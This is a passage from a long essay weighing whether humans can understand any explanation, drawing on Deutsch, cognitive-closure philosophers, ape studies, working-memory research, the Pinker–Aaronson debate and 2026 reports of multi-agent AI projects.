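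In another reply to DragonGod, a commenter challenges the idea that a jump to universality has to be the last one. The commenter notes that a number system that can write any whole number, like the Indian one in Deutsch's example, can't necessarily write fractions or complex numbers. Mathematicians have repeatedly extended their numbers, and nobody knows what a system for every possible kind of number would look like. A mind might likewise be universal only over the explanations people have met so far.

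### LeCun, Hassabis and the no-free-lunch theorem

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people think of themselves as general only because they don't notice how specialised they are. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't search through the possible moves fast enough or remember enough of them. Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported. In Hassabis's view, human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and such systems can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought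 it impressive that people had invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

Hassabis moves too quickly from running programs to learning them. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the program. One crude way to find it is to try every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one fits the data. This makes Hassabis's claim true in principle. But there are more programs 300 bits long than atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits can store only about 38 letters of text. Any learner that succeeds in practice has to skip nearly all possible programs, so it needs a built-in or acquired sense of which ones to try.

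Hassabis conceded to LeCun that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, and he cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose, for example, that a light is either on or off on each of four days, which gives 16 possible histories. One learner always predicts that the light will do the same as the day before. It makes three predictions in each history, 48 in all, and gets 24 right. A learner that always predicts the opposite also gets 24 right. So does any other learner, because whatever has happened so far, the light is on the next day in exactly half of the histories still possible.

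But a real light that was on yesterday is more likely to be on today, so the first learner does better in practice. Its advantage comes entirely from an assumption that happens to fit our world. So LeCun is right that brains are specialised, at least for worlds with the kinds of patterns ours has.

The theorem doesn't support much more than that. It gives every possible history equal weight, and nearly all long histories are patternless noise that nobody needs to predict. Among the patterns that do occur, one learner can beat another at everything, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people at every task. It applies to machines as much as to brains, and it doesn't show that any idea is out of people's reach. Someone who expects a light to stay on can still notice that it comes on every other day, if they watch it for long enough.

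Deutsch and Pinker had much the same argument about washing machines. Deutsch pointed out that manufacturers used to design special circuits for them but now program a general-purpose chip because it is cheaper. Pinker replied that it would be unwise to play video games on that chip. Both are right, because the chip could be able to compute something, as Deutsch argues, and still be bad at it, as Pinker argues.

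### Cognitive closure

Several philosophers have argued that the human mind has limits that no amount of time would remove. Colin McGinn named this condition cognitive closure. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, under which a mind is closed to a property if its "concept-forming procedures" can't extend to a grasp of it. The obstacle has to lie in the mind. Our inability to see past the edge of the observable universe doesn't count, because an alien in our position couldn't see past it either.

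Jerry Fodor thought that every mind is closed to some thoughts. A brick has no beliefs and learns nothing, because it lacks the right internal structure. Anything that has beliefs must have such a structure, and Fodor found it hard to see how a structure could leave a mind free to hold any belief. He concluded that there are bound to be thoughts people are unequipped to think. His argument covers any cognitive system, so it would apply to AGIs too. If their structure differed from ours, each side might have thoughts the other could never have.

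The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar view through the study of language. He argues that children learn to speak so quickly because they are born with a kind of template for human grammars. The same template would stop them from learning as easily an alien language that didn't fit it. Chomsky suggests that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories available to them and puts others out of reach. He therefore separates problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. Heredity was a problem, and biologists solved it when they worked out the structure of DNA. Chomsky doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

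McGinn's proposed mysteries include free will, the self, meaning, and how a brain produces consciousness. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, as particles make up objects and words make up sentences. Consciousness doesn't seem to be built from brain parts in this way. McGinn believes it has a natural explanation that human minds can't reach.

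Thomas Nagel suggests that some facts about one subjective point of view can't be expressed from an objective one, or from anybody else's. His famous example is what it's like to be a bat. This limit would apply to any being that isn't a bat, including a machine, so it gives machines no special advantage. But in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel also considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. He asks us to imagine beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the way ours exceeds that of these people.

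#### The replies

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that biology limits how people can think but denies that these limits must put part of the world beyond their understanding. He argues that Fodor and Chomsky confuse a way of representing something with the thing itself. Alien scientists might describe magnetism in terms no human could learn, but people could still describe the same magnetism with their own equations. Vlerick also rejects McGinn's account of how people understand things, because sciences that rely on statistics, such as epidemiology, don't seem to fit it.

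The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in a 1991 review that McGinn had set limits to human understanding without looking at the concepts brain scientists had developed. Vlerick and Boudry add that McGinn's evidence is mostly about how baffled people feel. People can have a true theory and still be baffled by it. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in two places at once, and physicists can predict its behavior very accurately even if none of them can picture it.

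*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives a clearer example from geometry. A tesseract is the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can visualise one as they can a cube, but mathematicians know that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and they can work out its symmetries. Boudry and colleagues argue that Chomsky and McGinn focus too much on what a single brain can do without equipment. People detect ultraviolet light with instruments and model the climate with computers, though they can do neither unaided. These aids can be combined in endless ways, and Boudry and colleagues doubt that science will ever come to a complete stop. They think any limit is more likely to show up as slower progress at greater cost.

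These replies succeed against Fodor and Chomsky, who show at most that closure is possible, but they don't establish Deutsch's claim that a person could understand any explanation. Boudry and colleagues require only that people understand things collectively. They grant that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but say that the scientific community does. This is close to the systems reply to Searle and has the same drawback. If scientists hand more of the work to computers each year, the community with its machines could understand more and more while the people in it understood a shrinking share.

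### Why nobody can give an example

An example of an unthinkable thought would settle the matter, but nobody can produce one. To show that it was a thought and not nonsense, you would have to explain it to somebody, and then it would be thinkable. McGinn can only point to questions that nobody has answered. Heredity was once such a question, and Vlerick says there is no way to pinpoint which of today's are mysteries. Deutsch's side can list any number of strange ideas that people have grasped, but the list would look the same whether or not there were others they couldn't grasp.

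One of DragonGod's readers made this point by quoting his claim that people can grasp anything and adding the signature "a human". The reader asked what a human would observe if some things were beyond us. Deutsch came close to answering this in his conversation with Pinker, though he was making a different point. He imagined a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity, whose designers had made it incapable of thinking about uranium. It would have explored every option open to it and eventually got stuck, and it could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch meant that nobody can limit in advance what a creative mind can think about without crippling it. But the machine couldn't have known about its limit, because to know what it was missing it would have had to think about uranium. It would only have had a problem it couldn't solve, and people also have many problems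 they can't solve.

Each side tries to make the other prove its case. Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who calls something a mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could do that, since most of the possible tools don't exist yet. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could prove his own view wrong either. Deutsch asks for an explanation of why understanding would have a limit, and Fodor and Chomsky answer that minds have a fixed structure. This explanation is weak because it doesn't predict where the limit lies, but it is better than an appeal to the supernatural.

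Another of DragonGod's readers turned the dispute into a puzzle. A vastly superior being puts you in a simulated universe and tells you there is a way out, which any superintelligence would find after trying a few thousand obvious options. You have eternal youth, unlimited resources and everything people have ever written. You can summon as many helpers as you like, as long as none of them is smarter than you. You will get out eventually if Deutsch is right, but if he is wrong you might search forever, and after a billion years you still wouldn't know whether the exit was beyond you or you just hadn't found it yet.

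## Can more capacity turn into a different kind of thought?

No one can name a thought that is beyond human understanding, but some people argue by analogy with chimpanzees that AGI will have ideas we could never follow, however patiently it explained them. Whether the analogy is good depends on what separates us from apes. If our ancestors only gained more of the mental capacity that apes already have, a machine with still more might have thoughts that are beyond us. But if they crossed a threshold into a different kind of thought, we may already be on the same side of it as any machine could be.

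### A break in kind

Charles Darwin wrote that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that only people can reason about relations between relations. A bird's nest looks nothing like a doghouse, but even preschool children can see that the nest is to the bird as the doghouse is to the dog. On this view, other animals can notice observable relations, such as one monkey usually giving way to another, but they can't compare those relations with each other or explain them by invisible causes, such as gravity or another animal's beliefs.

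Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, a baboon sees a set of icons that are either all alike or all different, and has to choose another set of the same sort. Two baboons learned to do this with 16 icons in each set. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the baboons did no better than chance if the two were different, but as well as before if they were alike. The same change hardly affected people's performance. Penn and colleagues infer that the baboons had only been judging how varied each set looked. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and zero for identical icons, so two different icons are harder to tell from identical ones by variety than 16 are.

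In another experiment, four capuchin monkeys had to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop through a hole into a trap. After about 90 attempts, one monkey learned to push the food away from the hole. When the experimenters turned the tube over so that the hole faced upwards and food could no longer fall through it, the monkey still avoided it. Three of seven chimpanzees also learned to avoid the trap, but none showed any sign of knowing when they needed to.

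Penn and colleagues doubt that language alone explains the gap between human and animal minds. They describe a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences, but who still managed his family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. His case is weak evidence because he had used language for years before the damage. Better evidence comes from apes, none of which has mastered grammar despite decades of attempts to teach them symbols. This suggests that a mind needs something else before it can learn a language.

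Holyoak had helped develop a computer model of analogical reasoning in which simulated neurons have to keep track of who plays which role, so that "John loves Mary" isn't confused with "Mary loves John". This was hard to achieve, and Penn and colleagues also doubt that our ancestors gained the ability as a by-product of a bigger brain with more processing capacity.

The break they describe is less absolute than their title suggests. They accept that it evolved gradually, and they say in a note that all differences in biology are ultimately matters of degree. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf replies in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) that the gap looks sharp because all our closest relatives have died out. If Neanderthals were still around to take these tests, psychologists might see a gradual range of abilities instead.

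### More of what apes already have

Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), think that a difference in quantity explains the whole gap between human intelligence and that of other animals. The quantity is information capacity, meaning how much information a brain can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They argue that genetic changes packed more neurons into our ancestors' brains, and that language, mathematics and reasoning about other minds followed.

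People are better than apes at almost everything, which suggests that they don't have just one special ability. If they did, they should be no better than apes at tasks that don't use it. Children aged three to five took about 203 attempts to reach 90% accuracy at finding the odd one out among three wooden objects, while chimpanzees took 2,208 and monkeys took 3,508. People can memorise 2,500 pictures in five hours, while baboons needed three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

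Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a bonobo and a child who had similar language training from infancy. The bonobo understood word order well enough to tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but it had trouble with sentences like "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which have simple grammar but more items to remember.

More memory could produce a new ability, not just a better score. In the sequences ABBA, CDDC and EFFE, the first and last letters match, and so do the middle two. A learner that can hold only three letters in mind at a time sees ABB and then BBA, but never the first and last letters together. It could watch such sequences for years without finding the rule, while a learner that can hold four letters might find it in a minute.

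Something like this seems to happen as children grow. In one test, a child watches someone put an object in a box and leave, then sees the object moved to a basket. Children under about five often expect the person to look in the basket. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that a child's capacity to combine relations explains 80% of the age-related variation in scores on such tests between the ages of three and five, even though psychologists can measure that capacity with tasks unrelated to other minds.

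"Capacity" is too broad a term in this account. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people. If room for four or five items were enough, those chimpanzees should find four-item rules easily, but apes usually fail at such rules without help. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that how long a memory lasts and how quickly it reaches the rest of the brain also matter. They may well be right, but a term this broad could cover almost any difference between two brains, and they admit that capacity is hard to measure directly.

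### Symbols and culture

Chimpanzees that have learned a token for "same" can pass tests of relations between relations that other chimpanzees usually fail. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals don't reason about such relations as people do, but asks whether external systems of symbols produced the difference. Louise Barrett, in a commentary published with the article by Penn and colleagues, suggests that the human revolution may have happened outside the head. For example, perhaps people can picture overlapping circles to solve a logic problem only because somebody first drew such circles on paper. The psychologists Tomasello and Rakoczy go further and claim that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like any other great ape.

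Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people and their symbols don't come to think like people. But it probably explains most of the difference in thinking between a Stone Age hunter and a physicist, whose brains are much the same. If a machine's advantage over us were also cultural, we could close some of the gap by learning its concepts, as the chimpanzees did with their tokens.

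### What the apes tell us about machines

Deutsch's view is closest to that of Penn and colleagues, since he thinks a small piece of code made the difference between apes and people. If he is right, the chimpanzee analogy fails, because chimpanzees lack the crucial ability, while people and AGIs would both have it. There could still be a second threshold above people. Experiments on apes can't show whether there is one, and people might be unable to predict it, just as a chimpanzee could not have predicted the first.

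If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, Deutsch's opponents can accept his claim that minds differ only in hardware and still expect machines to develop abilities that look new in kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to understand. They would presumably also reject Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind with less memory, because on their account the extra memory makes a mind human.

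They support their case with results from the theory of computing. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can check whether a string just repeats "ab", but not whether a string of any length has as many a's as b's, because a long enough string would require it to count higher than its memory allows. A second tape doesn't let a Turing machine solve any new problems, but more memory for inputs of a given length does. However, these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and every brain has a fixed size. They show that more capacity can make new kinds of problems solvable, but not that human and ape brains differ in this way.

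They do expose an assumption in Deutsch's argument. Unlike an unaided brain, a universal machine has as much memory as it needs. Deutsch answers that people can add to their memory with paper. Whether that is enough depends on what sort of memory people are short of.

### How much fits in mind at once

Working memory is the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items. Later researchers lowered the estimate, and Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a central limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults. An item can be any size. The letters c, a and t are three items until you read them as the single item "cat". Psychologists call such a unit a chunk.

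Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), argue that reasoning is limited by the number of variables a person can relate to each other at once, which they put at about four. Their example of choosing a restaurant is easy to extend. Suppose that hungry people spend more on dinner, that hunger makes a bigger difference to the rich than to the poor, and that this gap between rich and poor is wider on important occasions. With some effort, most people can keep track of these four variables (hunger, wealth, occasion and the bill). But if the gap also widens more among friends than among family, and this last difference reverses in winter, hardly anyone can see the whole pattern, even though each statement is easy to understand on its own.

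*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested this limit on 30 academics used to interpreting such data. They had to complete sentences describing graphs of made-up results. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, which are like the first half of the dinner example. On five-way interactions, which are like the whole example, they did no better than chance. "I kept losing information," one said, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005).

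Those academics knew they were lost, but people don't always notice when they are. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task, leave something out and make the wrong decision.

### Does paper remove the limit?

People do understand things with more than four variables. Halford and colleagues describe two ways they manage this. One is to work through a problem in steps. "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed" is nearly unreadable because the reader has to keep five roles open until the end. "The actor liked the teacher that watched the clown that laughed" describes the same events but lets the reader handle one verb at a time.

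The other way is chunking, which treats a relation between several variables as a single variable. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver reads it as one number on a dial. Physicists build acceleration out of speeds, then define force as mass times acceleration, which involves only three variables. Without the chunks, the same law would relate a force to a mass, two distances and three times. But people can't see the relations inside a chunk while using it. To work out that a car's speed quadruples when it covers twice the distance in half the time, they have to unpack speed into distance and time again.

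Deutsch's short explanations would have to work this way in a real brain. Four places are enough for a theory of any size if it divides into suitable chunks, but they may not be enough when every part depends on every other. In the dinner example, treating wealth and the occasion as a single chunk would hide the difference that the pattern is about.

Paper helps even then. If each of the five conditions has two values, there are 32 combinations, each with its own average bill. To measure the five-way interaction, you can write the 32 averages in a column, give 16 of them a plus sign and the other 16 a minus sign according to a simple rule, and add them up. A patient twelve-year-old could do this in ten minutes and would then know how strong the interaction was, but still couldn't grasp the pattern.

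Diagrams make some patterns visible, but the academics in Halford's experiment had graphs in front of them and still failed. Even a very simple graph can mislead. Boger and Franconeri, in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph* (2024), showed people four bars giving the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12. One of the children had shrunk. When the graph grouped the bars by age, 44% of viewers missed this after 15 seconds. When it put each child's two bars side by side, nobody missed it. The groups had only about 20 people each, but larger tests with other graphs gave similar results. The better graph works because its designer already knew which comparison mattered, which someone exploring new data doesn't know.

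The same problem arises with working in steps. Halford and colleagues discuss a balance scale with weights at different distances from the centre. You can predict which side will go down by multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the products, and no step involves more than three quantities. But to invent this method, you have to realise that the two weights and two distances all matter together. Children below about eleven find the task difficult, and even adults rarely use the multiplication rule unless somebody teaches them.

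Paper and diagrams therefore work around the limit without removing it, and they probably help people more with following ideas than with discovering them. Four variables can form 11 interacting groups of two or more, and forty can form about 1.1 trillion. A machine that could relate forty variables at once might find methods that no person would have thought of, and people might still be able to learn them afterwards. But Deutsch's universal explainers are supposed to create explanations as well as understand them. He could reply that people would eventually find such methods themselves, or that they could enlarge their working memory with implants.

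### Networks that gain abilities as they grow

AI developers regularly train larger versions of the same kind of neural network on more data. This resembles an experiment nobody can do, enlarging an ape's brain to see whether it starts to reason like a person's. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that performance often improves along a smooth curve as networks grow. On some tasks that seem to need human-like intelligence, however, models score above the minimum only once they have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In chess, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods with more computing power also beat programs that relied on knowledge built in by experts.

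In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere called abilities that appear only in larger models "emergent". A group at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the sudden gains came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. At 90% per digit that rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers will see the model fail almost every time and then suddenly succeed, even though it was improving steadily.

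The Stanford group had a good point about the curves, but the new abilities can still be real. A steady improvement can make a sharp difference to what a system is good for. For example, a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct still reaches the wrong person. Cantlon and Piantadosi think something similar happened with people.

In 2024 they could still describe it as contested whether neural networks truly reason as humans do. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 leave little doubt that language models can handle relations between relations. This weakens Penn and colleagues' case against capacity, since nobody built a special module for analogy into these models. But nearly all of them use one design, the transformer, which lets the model relate each word directly to the others in a text. Engineers may have needed to find a suitable design before size could help,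 as Penn and colleagues think evolution did. Developers have also changed how they train the models, so the gains can't be due to size alone.

Making models larger has not given them every ability either. In the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which any toddler can do. GPT-5's parameters stopped changing when its training ended, so a larger model of the same design would have the same problem.

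## How much could speed, memory and copying achieve on their own?

Suppose Deutsch is right, and an AGI could think nothing that a person could not also think. It would still have better hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that lists the differences:

| | Human brain | Machine (2014) |
|---|---|---|
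| Speed of parts | neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | a processor does about 2 billion steps a second |
| Speed of internal signals | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Number of parts | just under 100 billion neurons | enough to fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | four or five chunks | no comparable limit |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | about a hundred times that in a cheap smartphone |

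Slow signals also limit how big a brain can usefully get. A nerve signal can cross a brain 60 centimetres wide and return in a hundredth of a second. In the same time, light could cross and return in a machine 1,500 kilometres wide, about the size of a dwarf planet. Brains also tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades.

Machines don't think ten million times faster than people, despite the difference in speed shown in the first row. A brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once, while a language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. Bostrom himself said the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers in 2014.

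Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents at the company wrote about six billion tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word) in 11 days in September 2026. That is about 6,300 tokens a second for the whole team. Anthropic says only that there were "dozens" of agents, but if there were fifty, each wrote about 126 tokens a second. In ordinary English, that would be roughly forty times as fast as a person talks.

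Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, writes up to 30% faster than the model before it. An optional fast mode makes it up to 2.5 times faster still, for twice the price (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At the standard price of $40 per million output tokens, six billion tokens would cost $240,000.

Copying may matter more than speed. Each new surgeon takes more than ten years to train, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program exactly, as often as they like. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program pooling their memories every hour, so that each would know whatever any of them had just learned. He thought they would also avoid the quarrels that slow down human organisations, because they would all share a goal. But he didn't expect the first brain emulations to be able to pool memories, because memories can only move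 between minds that store them in the same format.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

In 2022 Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether advantages like these would add up to superintelligence. Pinker thought the idea of general intelligence was meaningless. He expected "just better and better gadgets", because he thought there were as many kinds of intelligence as goals and environments.

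Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence, but gave an example that would qualify: a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. If thinking is computation, the program could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. It would then reach general relativity in less than four days, whereas Einstein took another ten years. Aaronson added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, each able to talk to thousands of copies. He thought the original humans would have little left to do except understand the results, put them into practice and enjoy their lives.

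Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and had proposed a world government as the only way to save mankind, and thinking faster would only have led him to the same mistakes sooner.

Pinker's main objection was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Suppose a theory consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, such as whether light needs a medium to travel through. Ten choices allow 1,024 theories, and every further choice doubles the number. If a mind could check every theory with 40 choices in a year, a mind a thousand times faster could check every theory with 50. A theory with 100 choices would still take the faster mind up to about 80,000 times the age of the universe. A thousand copies sharing the work would add another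 ten choices. Even Bostrom's factor of ten million would add only about 23 choices.

One of Aaronson's readers objected that a thousandfold speed-up only makes the search run a thousand times faster. That's true, but the speed-up matters when the search is already almost feasible. A search that would have taken a year would take less than nine hours.

Aaronson had a better answer, which was that Einstein didn't find relativity by checking every possible theory. Einstein had a sense of which ideas were worth trying, and an exact simulation of him would have the same sense. Pinker had said that progress depends on the quality of the search, but Aaronson's machine would search as well as Einstein even before it was sped up. Aaronson chose a copy of Einstein rather than something cleverer so that nobody could call it impossible. His answer is right, and the calculation about exhaustive search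 applies only to a mind with no shortcuts.

It's less clear how much more Einstein would have achieved by thinking faster. The computer scientist Ernest Davis asked Aaronson to imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. The result would probably be thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would produce his great papers in about a week, but doubted anyone could say how much more would follow.

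The real Einstein's later career supports Davis. He lived for 50 years after his first paper on relativity, which the program would get through in about 18 days. It would spend more than half of that time looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, which the real Einstein never found. Nobody knows what it would do with the other 347 days of the year. Aaronson conceded that a thousand years at his peak might not have given Einstein many more ideas, but he called this a radical position and not a reasonable default. The program could also have a von Neumann to argue with, who could tell it on the eighth day that the search was a waste of time, whereas the real Einstein had only the colleagues he met in one lifetime.

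Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that people can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but no single thing called "superpower" does both, and making steroids stronger won't produce it. Aaronson replied that brain size was limited because babies have to fit through the birth canal and adults have to carry and feed their brains, and that evolution had not selected for skill at algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think that human brains were anywhere near the best that physics allows.

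Recent evidence counts against Pinker's prediction of separate gadgets. In 2026 a single model, Claude Fable 5.2, designed three working electronic devices together with a circuit board company and directed more than a thousand copies of itself as they built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The model also worked on the mathematics described below.

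### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's other objection was that thinking faster would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. Aaronson had allowed for this, since his Einstein could propose experiments but would have to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for the answers.

Suppose a project takes ten years, and researchers spend two of them waiting for experiments. If they think a thousand times faster, the other eight years shrink to about three days. The project now takes two years and three days, so it goes about five times faster. Even infinitely fast thinkers couldn't finish it more than five times faster. Computer engineers use the same calculation, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it can run faster.

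General relativity shows how much the waiting can vary. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, so Einstein could check his new theory against their figures immediately. He also predicted how much the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, but to test that, astronomers had to photograph stars during a total solar eclipse. They didn't succeed until 1919, more than three years after he had finished the theory. To the fast Einstein, that wait would have felt like over 3,000 years.

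In the discussion on Aaronson's blog, Mateus Araújo argued that physicists had the theoretical basis for special relativity by 1862. If so, a fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years earlier without any new experiment. Some of the delay in scientific discovery came from a shortage of thinking, and machines could remove that part of the delay.

They might also reduce the waiting, by choosing experiments better or by calculating what laboratories used to measure. Mediasat reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of certain viruses' protein shells, and that the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells in testing. If such methods halved the two years of waiting in the example, the project would go about ten times faster instead of five.

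So experiments limit how fast science can go, but they do little to protect scientists' jobs. A human team would wait the same two years for experiments as the machines, then need eight more years for the thinking. People would still have work in the laboratory unless robots could run the experiments, but theoretical physicists would not have even that protection.

### Does complexity theory set a limit?

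Some critics generalize Pinker's point about search using computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, the work seems to grow so fast that even an enormous computer can solve only slightly larger cases than a small one.

The writer Ramez Naam argued that machines may find it increasingly hard to design better machines. Suppose that designing a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard. A machine with twice its designers' intelligence could then design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be literally true, because the machine could copy itself and get 100%. Naam's point makes more sense as a claim that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last. Gwern accepts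 that this may happen, but the gains could still take machines far beyond the human level before they stopped.

The essay, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, then criticizes the general argument, which holds only if several premises are all true. Most useful problems must be too hard to solve except in small cases, so that even the best thinker can solve only slightly larger ones. Solving those must bring only slightly larger rewards, and these must never add up to much. Gwern thinks each premise is doubtful or false.

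The theorems about hard problems usually concern the worst case and exact answers, and people rarely need to solve the worst case or find an exact answer. The travelling salesman problem is the standard example of a hard problem, yet programs have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

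Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, meaning how fast a particular machine does each step. A program that takes a second and one that takes an hour count as equally good if their running times grow at the same rate. This is reasonable for classifying problems, but the difference matters to someone who has to compete with the faster program.

A small advantage can decide a competition, and it can grow over time. Gwern's example is a chess match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and Komodo, the top engine of 2016. Based on their ratings, Komodo would win about 94% of the games. If draws are ignored, Carlsen would win a best-of-five match only about once in 500 attempts. Komodo's advantage on each move would be smaller than its advantage over a whole game. A company that makes slightly worse decisions than its rival every day for ten years could lose in a similar way.

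Brains show diminishing returns from extra neurons. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, yet Gwern remarks that cats don't seem as good at catching mice as one might expect. People have about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Even if each extra neuron added less than the one before, together they gave people control over what happens to cats.

Gwern makes a similar reply to arguments like Deutsch's, which start from the fact that people and machines can compute the same things. In his example, an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might be able to work out human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

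These replies show that complexity theory sets no useful ceiling on what machines could do, but they don't establish how far machines will get. The chess example also depends on having an opponent to beat, whereas a disease doesn't become easier to cure because one researcher is slightly better than another.

### A thousand copies of the same mind

More researchers don't always produce more discoveries. In *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who had compared lists of significant advances estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He thought this was because scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed.

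If he is right, machines could do better than people, since they can read everything their colleagues write. But lists of significant advances tend to be about the same length for every period, however much happened in it. Another commenter, who worked on the material graphene, gave a different explanation, which was that the first experiments were simple and the next ones were much harder. Copies of a machine would face the same problem and would reach the hard experiments sooner.

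Copies also tend to think alike, so a thousand copies of Einstein might all have the same idea. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started to build a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. When the researchers asked each of a group of agents to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

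Copies that share a goal also may not work well together, though Bostrom expected them to. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With two older models, larger teams got a smaller share of their work into the finished program because the agents' changes conflicted. With most newer models, the agents avoided this by rarely editing each other's files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and combined most of their work.

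Agents do much better on work that splits into separate parts. A team of 45 agents found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source programs, while agents working alone found 21. The team used about four times as much text and was free to search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the team and the lone agents found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the team was useful mainly because it looked in different places.

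### What teams of agents did in 2026

Two of the largest projects translated existing proofs into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to translate it into Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years, but Anthropic's agents did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave them only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prioritize.

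Although the agents had a data centre's storage, their first attempts failed because they lost track of what they had already done. They succeeded once they had a shared chart showing which theorems depended on which others, which helped them much as pencil and paper help people.

Mediasat reported that in November a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents did the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. If the first team had fifty agents, the second was twenty times as large and also used a newer model, so adding agents increased speed much less than proportionally.

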